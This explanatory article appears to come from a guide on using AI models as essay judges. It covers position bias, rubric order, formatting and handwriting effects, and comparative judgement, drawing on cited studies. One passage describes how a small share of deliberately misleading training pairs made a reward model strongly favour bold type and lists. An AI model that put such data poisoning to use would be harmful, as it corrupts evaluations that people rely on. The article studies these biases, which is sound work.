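Separate calls make scores independent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Xie and Alanwar's models gave one verdict alone and another in most batches, the batch verdict was sometimes closer to the human one. Some developers batch texts deliberately for this reason. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models judged more reliably when they saw several items together, although it also reports a failure caused by items influencing each other. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025)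 describes BatchEval, a method that mixes answers of different quality in each batch and scores them over several rounds to give the judge a better sense of the scale. A teacher who reads a few essays before marking any does much the same. Batching may be worth trying when only the average quality of many texts matters, but it's harder to justify when each score decides a student's grade.

Even in a fresh call with one essay, earlier scores can affect later ones if the judge gives separate marks for features such as argument and grammar. Sunkavalli found a halo effect among marks given in a single call, and using a separate call for each feature halved it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also found that checking several criteria in one call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Kimi K2.6's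 overall result on coding tasks fell by 20 points when each call covered two criteria instead of one, but the drop was much smaller on research tasks.

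## Does an AI judge favour an answer because of its place in the prompt?

Many AI judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, including some of the strongest models of early 2026. The favoured place varies between models, and the same model can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. The bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Scoring essays one at a time doesn't completely avoid the problem, because the order of the rubric can also affect the score.

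### The swap test

Suppose a judge has to choose between the phone essay and a classmate's essay. A developer can check whether their order matters in four steps:

1. Put the phone essay first as answer A and the classmate's essay second as answer B, and record the verdict.
2. In a fresh call, reverse the essays and change nothing else.
3. Translate both verdicts from letters into essays, since A now stands for the classmate's essay.
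4. Compare the two results.

The verdict followed the essay if the phone essay wins in both orders, and the place if A wins in both. The judge can also pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, count such cases separately because they show no steady preference for either an essay or a place.

A single pair proves little, so developers run the test on many. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for comparing writing samples, measures the share of pairs that keep the same winner. When the winner changes, the judge has picked the same place twice, and it also helps to count which place that was. An undecided judge with no position bias would pick the first place both times about as often as the second.

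Repeating a comparison in the same order is no substitute for swapping the answers, because a judge can favour the same place each time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. The small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but when each pair appeared in both orders, it chose the answer in one of the two places about 69% of the time.

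The swap test can't distinguish a preference for first place from a preference for the letter A, because whichever essay comes first is labelled A. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of wording, order and labels in ten frontier models by varying each independently in yes-or-no questions. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from words and positions. Several of the newest models had a different bias, towards a particular verdict, which rearranging the words and positions couldn't expose. A developer can separate letter from place by repeating the swap test with the first essay labelled B.

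### Results since 2023

Two 2023 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Zheng and colleagues, reported that swapping the order of two answers could reverse a model's verdict. According to Norman and colleagues, 25% to 50% of verdicts were reversed in earlier research. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments, found that judges were more consistent and fairer when the answers differed more in quality.

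*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran the swap test on 1,000 pairs of news summaries. The table shows how many verdicts changed and which place benefited. "Other" covers changes in which neither place won both times.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | First place won twice | Second place won twice | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
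| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's extreme preference for the second summary was probably real, rather than the result of a programming mistake. If the software had failed to swap the summaries, the first one would still have won in a large share of pairs, because human raters preferred it about 40% of the time. The preference may not extend to other prompts and tasks. On Norman and colleagues' chatbot answers, the same model's verdicts were within about four percentage points of an even split.

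GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

Prompts and answers differed between those experiments, so a test of one model on two tasks is more informative. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports such a test. GPT-5.4-mini compared pairs drawn from 200 essays by tenth-grade students. It kept its verdict on 73% of pairs when the essays swapped places, and 97% of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the second essay. When it chose which of two school texts was easier to understand, 97% of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from the judge's results on another.

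### The strongest judges of early 2026

Norman and colleagues found little overall preference for either place in some of the strongest models. Answers in one place won 50.4% of verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, 53.8% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58.3% from GPT-5.4. The researchers had turned off built-in reasoning in Gemini and GPT, which might have changed the results.

Other tests give a different ranking. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where judges compared chatbot responses involving advertising, swapping the order of the responses changed 30–32% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and 27–28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Of the eight judges, only GPT-5.4 had no clear overall preference for one place in either condition. But when @LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, GPT-5.4 was the worst, reversing 66% of its decisive verdicts even with its reasoning set to high. The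 median model reversed 45%.

Norman and colleagues' percentages show only the net preference, so a judge that favours the first answer in half of the pairs and the second answer in the other half would seem unbiased. The advertising test instead counts every changed verdict, including changes to or from a tie.

The 45% reversal rate for stories isn't evidence of position bias by itself, because a judge that tossed a coin to choose between two equally good versions would reverse half of its verdicts. However, the first version shown did win 63% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 reversed 66% of its verdicts, which is more than coin tosses would produce. If the versions were equally good, a judge would have to pick the same position about 78% of the time to reverse that many.

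Order matters less when the answers differ more in quality. In *AgentLens* (2026), AI judges reviewed the work of a strong and a weak coding agent, and the difference between the two kept the same direction on all five measures when their order was swapped. These measures are averages over many reviews, so individual verdicts may still have changed. Newer models have since overtaken all the judges in these tests, and the tests disagree with each other, which is a good reason to check each new judge on the task it will do.

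### What swapping repairs

A small model of the judge shows what the swap test can correct. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of an outcome divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Suppose that

log-odds of choosing the first answer = quality difference + position term

The quality difference is positive when the first answer is better, and the position term is positive when the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Suppose the phone essay is better than the classmate's by 1, and the position term is also 1.

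- With the phone essay first, the log-odds are 1 + 1 = 2, so it wins 88% of the time.
- With the phone essay second, the log-odds of choosing the classmate's essay are −1 + 1 = 0, so the phone essay wins 50% of the time.

Across both orders, the phone essay wins 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time. Swapping the order removes the advantage of being first but leaves the preference for the better essay weaker than an unbiased judge's.

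Zhang and colleagues use a model of this kind to prove that judging a pair in only one order can't separate quality from position bias. Log-odds of 2 could come from a quality difference of 2 and no bias, or from equal essays and a position term of 2. The phone essay's log-odds are 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so the quality difference is half their sum, 1, and the position term is half the gap between them, also 1.

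Averaging the log-odds would therefore recover the correct 73%. The blurring comes from averaging verdicts or percentages. Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate log-odds, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the position term from many swapped verdicts instead.

Their estimates, converted to the formula above, give position terms of about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a term of −4.7, the phone essay would win 2% of the time when first and 99.7% of the time when second, or 51% on average. Swapping the order would make this judge fair to both essays, but its verdicts would contain almost no information about which essay is better.

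*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and many developers likewise don't average the two verdicts. If the two calls in the phone example are independent, the phone essay wins twice 44% of the time, the classmate's essay wins twice 6% of the time, and the verdicts disagree the other 50%. The phone essay therefore wins in 88% of the consistent results. The position term cancels out of this figure, so an unbiased judge would give the same 88%. But an unbiased judge's verdicts would disagree only 39% of the time, so the bias reduces the number of usable results.

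*WARP* (2026) compares AI-generated answers. When the order of the answers was swapped, Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek v3.2 had tie rates of 46% to 71%. The paper treats a higher tie rate as a sign of stronger position bias. This is risky because an unbiased judge can also produce many ties when the answers are close, as the 39% in the example shows.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm if the aim is to rank many texts, because texts of nearly equal quality belong close together in the ranking anyway and other comparisons help to place them. The small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 34% of essay pairs when the essays swapped places, and every inconsistent verdict favoured the first essay. Yet its ranking of the essays correlated with human scores at 0.668, about the same as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.674. Across judges and tasks,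 consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted ranking accuracy much better than overall consistency did.

This works because each essay takes part in many comparisons, in both orders. But if a single comparison decides which of two students gets a prize, position bias matters when their essays are close in quality.

### Two identical answers

If a judge is shown the same answer twice and prefers one copy, the text can't be the reason. Zheng and colleagues used this check in 2023.

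Current AI judges usually don't favour either position when the two answers are identical. Usami and colleagues gave four judges 102 pairs of identical answers, under two sets of instructions each, and allowed ties. In seven of the eight conditions, the judge called every pair a tie. In the eighth, gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy in two of the pairs. In a larger test of 485 pairs, another model called every pair a tie under both sets of instructions.

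Passing this check doesn't rule out position bias, because a model may detect that the texts are identical. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B rated all 40 pairs of identical non-blank answers as ties. The researchers then gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. In 58 of them, it picked the answer in the same position even after the two were swapped. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did so in only five pairs, although in 21 others it picked a winner in one order and rated the pair a tie in the other.

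*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Identical plain answers always tied, but order mattered when one answer included what looked like citations. The judge may pick a winner only when the answers visibly differ.

Different wording doesn't always make a judge's verdict depend on order. Usami and colleagues also compared pairs of computer programs that were written differently but gave the same results on every permitted input. Three judges called all 96 pairs ties in both orders. A judge can check whether two short programs do the same thing, but it has no similar way to check whether two essays are equally persuasive. For essays, lightly edited versions are therefore a more demanding test than exact copies.

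### Order inside a rubric

In pointwise judging, the judge often has to choose from a list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this as a multiple-choice question. They gave six open-weight models a rubric with a description for each score from 1 to 5. The models judged each text with ten versions of the rubric, which together put every score in every position twice. A judge without position bias should choose the score in each position about 20% of the time.

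On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly. A judge like Gemma-3-27B would tend to score the phone essay too high if the rubric ran from the worst band to the best, and too low if the bands were reversed.

Averaging over different orders cancels this preference, but it didn't always bring the scores closer to human ones. Averaging over ten orders, rather than using one order ten times, reliably improved the correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.083. The gains were clearest for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the same order ten times gave 8%.

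Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, which has nothing to do with position. With the same rubric, the judge gives nearly the same whole number each time, but averaging its scores over different rubrics produces fractions, which can separate texts that would otherwise tie. This may also help explain why reordering changed the top-ranked answer for 21–38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any position bias on average.

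Instructions reduced the bias less than reordering the options did. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step checking reduced it by 8%. Adding worked reference points at both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. Such instructions can also overcorrect. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a prompt meant to remove bias that led a model to choose option A only 26.6% of the time in a set-up where its choices had been more balanced.

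The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a single prompt asked for separate scores on criteria such as coherence and relevance, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst places was 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model and dataset, and the largest was 0.8.

### Raters and the order of categories

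Ballard, in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, studied the same change in people. Thirty-one novice raters scored the same 20 essays twice, five weeks apart, using an analytic rubric with its categories in one order and then the other. Ballard counterbalanced which version came first so that practice wouldn't favour either, and also tracked the raters' eye movements and tested what they remembered.

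A category's place affected how important raters thought it was, how much of its description they remembered, how much attention they paid to it and how severely they scored it. These effects were strongest for the first and last categories. The first category also influenced how severely raters scored the later ones, which is a halo effect.

Ballard's finding is the closest human precedent for any of the position effects in AI judges, because reordering the criteria changed the scores given by both human raters and AI judges. It is a precedent only for the order of criteria, since Ballard didn't rearrange the scores that raters could choose from. Ballard's summary also doesn't give the size of the changes or whether an early criterion gained or lost points, so we can't tell from it whether people and models shift in the same direction.

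Ballard suggests software that asks raters to score one category at a time in random order, but didn't test whether the random order helps people. The AI equivalent, averaging over different orders of criteria, improved Xu and colleagues' correlations with human scores in half of the 12 combinations.

### What could cause the bias?

Most of the research on order effects in human marking does little to explain why an AI judge would favour one place in the prompt. Fatigue can't build up between answer A and answer B. Contrast and assimilation depend on the quality of the neighbouring text, so they don't explain a fixed preference either. One possible reading of Gardiner's results is that whatever comes first gets extra weight. That could help a good first answer and hurt a bad one, but it doesn't predict that the second answer will win 794 times and the first only once.

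Research on human markers correctly suggested that borderline cases would be the easiest to influence. Order affects AI judges most when two answers are close in quality, much as Hughes and colleagues found that contrast affected average essays most. But any judge is easier to sway on a close decision, so this similarity is weak evidence that contrast and position bias have the same cause.

One explanation is that models use place to break ties. This fits the results for close pairs, but not the 908 changed verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5. Human raters called only about 15% of individual comparisons in that dataset ties, so most pairs can't have been too close to judge. Tie-breaking also doesn't explain why a model would favour one place over the other.

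Position bias may also come from the way models process text. Most language models work from left to right, so they process the second answer with access to the first, but the first without access to the second. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* describes a method that gives the model access to each answer while it processes the other, and ignores their order in the prompt. The method improved accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points when models judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems. This shows that removing the asymmetry is useful, but not that the asymmetry caused the bias, because a model that ignores order can't have a position bias, whatever the cause. Left-to-right processing may make the bias possible without determining which position it favours.

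Training probably affects the direction of the bias, because models given the same prompt can favour opposite ends of a rubric. It can't be the only influence, since GPT-5.4-mini favoured opposite positions in two tasks without any new training. To find out what caused the change, a researcher could keep the same pairs of essays and change one part of the prompt at a time, such as the question, the labels or the position of the instructions. If the bias reversed when the question changed from "Which is better?" to "Which is easier to understand?", the texts couldn't have caused the reversal.

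## Do AI judges reward formatting as teachers reward neat handwriting?

Most of the AI judges that researchers have tested rate an answer with headings, lists and bold type above the same answer in plain prose. This resembles a teacher's preference for neat handwriting, although a judge that receives text gets the formatting as characters rather than as the look of a page, with asterisks around bold words and a hash sign at the start of a heading. Models that read photographs of handwritten work often misread the words, and some of these mistakes raise the mark.

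### The same answer with and without formatting

Chatbots format their answers in markdown, a set of plain symbols that software displays as headings, lists and bold type. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, which shares its main title with Shi and colleagues' study of position bias, measured how much judges favour it. A model wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is

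share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

An unbiased judge would score 0. If there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge picks markdown 88% of the time. The last column of the table covers 30 pairs that people also judged.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Creative writing | Chose markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
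| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

Soumik and a volunteer chose markdown 57% of the time on those 30 pairs. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Four of the five AI judges therefore had a much more uniform preference than these two readers. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

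A judge can prefer formatting every time and still prefer it only slightly. Suppose that an AI judge and a teacher both think formatting is worth half a point out of 20, and each compares two versions of an essay that differ only in formatting. If the judge's assessment never varies, it will always choose the formatted version. If the teacher's sense of the gap between the versions varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same half-point preference produces a win rate of only 57%. The experiment shows that formatting decides close comparisons, but not how much better a plain essay has to be to beat a formatted one. A researcher could measure that by removing an argument from the formatted version and checking whether it still wins.

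Some readers care more about formatting than Soumik's two readers did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions with and without lists. They tested three AI judges and four reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like an answer and express this as a single number. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' preference for lists closely matched that of paid human readers.

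Part of the difference between the two groups of readers comes from how their preferences were counted. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority view of three readers for each pair, and if each reader prefers the list 80% of the time, the majority prefers it 90% of the time. This can't explain the whole difference, because majority voting would raise a 57% preference only to about 60%. Whether a judge's preference for lists counts as a bias therefore depends partly on which readers set the standard.

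There is less evidence on pointwise judging of essays. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that scored school students' argumentative essays from 1 to 6. The researchers changed only the spacing, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces or indenting lines. On average, the judges gave the expected score less often after these changes than after any other kind, including paraphrasing. Each test used only ten essays, so one changed score moved a judge's result by ten percentage points. Dev and colleagues also counted matching scores rather than measuring the size of the change, so it is unclear whether odd spacing raised or lowered the marks. There still seems to be no pointwise effect size (d) for headings or bold type in student essays to compare with the figures for handwriting.

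### Separating style from substance by regression

Fixed-content experiments need two versions of every answer. With ordinary comparisons, where one answer may be both better and more heavily formatted, researchers use regression. The best-known version, called style control, dates from 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied it to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous answers from two models. In simplified form, it is

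log-odds of A winning = (quality of A − quality of B) + γ × (formatting of A − formatting of B)

Here γ is how much voters favour formatting. The regression finds the values of γ and of each model's quality that best fit the recorded votes. Setting the formatting difference to zero then gives each model's chance of winning when both answers are formatted alike.

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each write many versions of the phone essay. When neither uses headings, A wins 55% of the time (log-odds of 0.2), so the quality difference is 0.2. When only A uses headings, it wins 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), so the effect of headings, γ, is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If A uses headings in nine out of ten comparisons and B never does, A wins about 71% overall, compared with 55% if their styles were the same.

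The calculation depends on the comparisons in which A left out its headings. If A always used headings and B never did, we couldn't separate quality from formatting using only their results. The regression would have to estimate γ from other chatbots, and we would have to assume that the estimate also applies to A and B.

Real versions include several features at once. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used length, headings, list items and bold type. They measured each as the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the total, so six bold phrases against two gives (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. In their experiment, AI agents trained chatbots that people then compared with one trained by the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's chatbot led the best of the others by 21 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes. With style held equal, the lead shrank to one point.

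The weights can be unstable. In *RSI Arena*, the weight for bold type fell from 0.223 in the first round, which had 795 usable votes, to −0.007 in the second, which had 1,096 votes and retrained chatbots.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from a French government website. Considered alone, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% when they added headings, lists, emoji and code blocks to the regression, and to 11%, in a slightly smaller sample, when they also included length and language. Odds 11% higher would turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. Emoji added about 3% to the odds, and lists had no clear effect of their own. Long answers tend to have more of all these features, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

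These votes came from people. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same regression to an AI judge's verdicts and found that length mattered most, followed by markdown features.

### When formatting really does help

When a user asks how to change a tyre, numbered steps are probably easier to follow than a paragraph, so voters who prefer them are responding to something useful. But the regression only has the number of list items and the result, so it includes this benefit in γ and removes it from the estimated quality of a chatbot that used lists well. The same happens with length when the longer answer is more complete.

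A single γ can also be wrong for particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown in maths but had no overall preference in creative writing, so a correction based on its average preference would penalise formatted stories too much and formatted proofs too little.

In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one fell by 48. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests and found no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both. The gap between them shows how much the ranking depends on style, but not how much of that style helped the reader. A researcher could test this by timing people as they answer questions about formatted and plain versions of a response.

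### Removing formatting before judging

A developer can also remove the formatting before the judge sees it. Soumik recommends either this or telling the judge to disregard formatting, but tested neither. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

Deleting the asterisks from the phone essay doesn't change its wording. Turning a list into a paragraph is riskier, because someone has to add linking words, which can make the argument seem better or worse. For student essays, it is probably safest to remove the symbols, standardise the spacing and leave the sentences alone. If the rubric gives marks for clear layout, even this would remove something that earned credit.

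*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adjusts the scores rather than the text, compressing them to allow for the judge's measured sensitivity to formatting. The corrected results correlated at 0.81 with the judge's original ranking. The correction therefore preserved most of the ranking, but the correlation doesn't show whether it made the ranking more accurate.

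### Handwritten pages

James presented the same compositions in good and poor handwriting, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on AI judges yet. Karimi compared GPT-4's marking of handwritten and typed essays and found it generally consistent, but scores on some criteria varied systematically with the format. Karimi didn't vary legibility, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

An experiment also has to distinguish a judge that misreads a messy essay from one that reads it correctly but marks it more harshly. A researcher could give the judge three forms of the phone essay: the correct text, the judge's own transcription of a messy handwritten copy, and a photograph of that copy. A difference between the first two scores would come from misreading. If the photograph scored lower than the transcription, the judge would probably be reacting to the handwriting.

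*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in transcribing handwriting from errors in applying the rubric. Three models transcribed and graded photographs of university students' solutions, and the researchers checked every decision that differed from the human one. Faulty transcription caused 87% of the errors made by the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. On the two questions from supervised exams, it caused 71% and 75%.

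Poor images could raise marks as well as lower them. Gemini 3 Flash was wrongly generous about 2.5 times as often as it was wrongly strict. When a photograph was blurry or rotated, models sometimes invented text that resembled the correct solution. No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions* describes the same fault with young children's writing, where a model can turn loops and dots into sophisticated sentences that are then judged better than other pupils' work. Brown found that messy handwriting could also raise marks from human examiners, but it did so by hiding errors, whereas these models add good work that the pupil didn't write.

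*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that models made almost no errors when grading perfect handwritten solutions, and takes this as evidence that reading isn't the main obstacle. But a model that fills illegible gaps with the expected answer would also give a perfect solution full marks. Imperfect solutions are a better test of reading. The paper found larger errors on those, which it attributes mainly to the reasoning needed to award partial credit.

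*Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of models failing to see the work. When models graded pupils' mathematical drawings directly, their agreement with the correct scores was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they were given a person's description of each drawing instead, agreement rose to 0.47, about the same as agreement between people.

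How often models misread handwriting depends on the task. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) tested models on 3,141 handwritten answers from 61 exams. The best model read 98.4% of them correctly, and its mistakes would have lowered the grade on three exams. Longer work is harder to transcribe, and reviewers in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) rated the transcription as problematic for 12.36% of 3,851 answers.

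A few misread letters probably matter less in an essay than in a calculation, where one wrong symbol can change the answer. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors to student responses before an AI system scored them. The effect on scores was very small or negligible until about 30% of the characters were wrong. At that rate, if the errors are spread at random, about one in six five-letter words has no errors. Human raters in the older experiments often lowered their scores for far fewer errors.

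Evidence is mixed on whether font affects a model's accuracy. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), models answered questions shown as images of text. Changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a handwriting font did the most harm. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found no clear difference between fonts, including cursive ones. Differences in the fonts and models tested may explain the conflict. Models in both papers were answering questions, not marking essays, so a drop in accuracy would mean they had trouble reading the text, not that they marked it down for its appearance.

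Some systems remove handwriting before judging, just as a developer might remove markdown. No More Marking transcribes scripts and has its AI judges compare the transcriptions. In one comparison, a teacher and the AI chose different scripts, and the teacher later conceded that poor handwriting had influenced the decision. Transcription protects pupils from that bias only if it is accurate. It must also keep their mistakes, because a model that silently corrects spelling would give weak spellers an advantage.

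### Where could the taste for formatting come from?

AI judges may have learned to prefer formatted answers from people. In 2024, Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues' *From Lists to Emojis* reported that human annotators and strong preference models both preferred lists, emoji and bold type. In a sample of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Those answers may also have been better in other ways, but a model trained on the choices can learn to treat structure itself as a sign of quality.

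A small amount of misleading training data can make a reward model favor bold type and lists. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added misleading pairs of answers to a set of 71,600 pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the preferred answer was identical to the other except for bold type, and in another 1.4% it was in list form. The resulting reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. This shows that training can cause the bias, but not that it did so in any particular commercial judge.

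*WorldPM* (2025) found that controlling for style made a large difference when a model predicted the choices of website users or GPT-4, but hardly any when it predicted expert ratings. Training an AI judge on expert ratings might therefore make it favour formatting less.

The other explanation resembles fluency, the idea that people mistake ease of reading for quality. For a model, the equivalent of easy text may be predictable text. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. If markdown is familiar from training, a judge might favour it because it is predictable.

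*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on languages rather than formatting. Judges chose between an English answer and one in another language, and most favoured English despite instructions to ignore the language. A judge's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

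When the researchers then added the language of the answers to a regression that already included perplexity, language still helped predict the verdict, especially for less common languages such as Yoruba, so the judges weren't just choosing the more predictable text. Zhou, Luo and colleagues warn that their perplexity measurements were noisy, which could make predictability look less important than it is.

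These results suggest that predictability probably does not fully explain formatting bias, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would measure the perplexity of Soumik's markdown and prose versions and check whether judges still preferred markdown when the prose was equally predictable. If they did, a learned preference for formatting would be the more likely cause.

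## Is comparing two answers side by side more prone to bias than scoring each alone?

In most direct tests, a confident tone or other surface feature sways an AI judge more when the judge compares two answers than when it scores each one alone. But comparison also picks up real differences in quality that separate scores miss. It also cancels out differences in how strict raters are, an advantage that attracted examiners long before there were AI judges.

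### Why examiners began to compare scripts

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed comparative judgement, which builds a scale from many decisions about which of two things has more of some quality. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* describes how researchers use it to put examination scripts on a single scale. Researchers first used it to compare standards between years and examination boards, and later to assess students' work, according to *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021).

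Suppose a strict rater would give the phone essay 9 and a classmate's essay 7, while a lenient rater would give them 13 and 11. Their marks for each essay differ by four points, but both raters prefer the phone essay. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) explains that each judge's severity cancels out because only the difference between the two pieces of work matters. A slow drift in severity also cancels out if it affects both essays equally.

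A presentation effect doesn't cancel out, because it affects only one of the essays. If messy handwriting makes every rater score the phone essay three points lower, they will all make the same unfair comparison.

Supporters of comparative judgement also argue that people are better at comparing things than at judging them in isolation. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* criticises the literature for treating this psychological claim superficially. The method does produce consistent rankings. When 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays, Whitehouse and Pollitt found a reliability of 0.97, where 1 means a perfectly dependable rank order. Some researchers think such figures are inflated, particularly when software uses earlier results to choose the next pairs. Judges could also agree closely because they share a bias, such as a preference for neat handwriting.

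### From choices to a scale

The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each essay a strength, here called a for essay A and b for essay B:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A are a − b. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices.

If the phone essay has a strength of 1 and the classmate's essay 0, the phone essay should win 73% of the time. It should beat a third essay with a strength of −1 in 88% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared those two. Adding 10 to every strength would not change these predictions, so the scale has no natural pass mark. To set one, an examination board has to include some essays whose grades it already knows.

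The formula assumes that all the choices fit one scale, which fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Brocai and Becker found almost no such cycles when six AI judges compared student essays and school texts. More often, a judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C but could separate A from C, as you would expect if the texts were small steps apart on one scale.

### How style can decide a close pair

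Style affects a side-by-side comparison most when the two essays are nearly equal in quality. Suppose one essay has a more confident tone, which adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning. If the essays are equally good, the tone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If the plainer essay is better by 2 in log-odds, the same tone lowers the plainer essay's chance only from 88% to 82%.

A pointwise judge scoring in whole numbers might give both essays 11, but rounding can hide a bias without removing it. If the confident tone adds 0.2 points to the judge's impression, an essay that would have seemed worth 11.1 seems worth 11.3 and still gets 11, while one that would have seemed worth 11.4 seems worth 11.6 and gets 12. Over many essays, about one in five would gain a whole point.

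If a developer then breaks ties with a coin toss, the confident version wins 60% of the time (20% outright, plus half of the 80% that tie), which is almost the same as the 62% from direct comparison. Whole-number scores therefore protect against the influence of style only if the developer accepts ties.

Comparison could also make the judge pay more attention to style, because when two essays make the same points, tone may be the most obvious difference between them.

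### The Cambridge experiment

Researchers at Cambridge Assessment, an English examination organisation, tested which features affect examiners who compare scripts. They made two versions of each of 40 GCSE chemistry scripts, with the same total mark. Volunteers copied out both versions of a script in the same handwriting. The researchers changed one feature in each group of ten scripts, such as the spelling and grammar, or whether questions that earned no marks were answered wrongly or left blank.

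Six senior examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four without seeing the marks. They didn't know that each script had two versions, and no pack contained both. Each ranking gave six paired comparisons, which the researchers analysed with a form of the Bradley–Terry formula. The last column below gives the chance, calculated with that formula, that the favoured version would beat the other.

| Favoured version | Advantage in log-odds | Equivalent in marks out of 60 | Chance of winning |
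|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | 0.85 | 2.1 | 70% |
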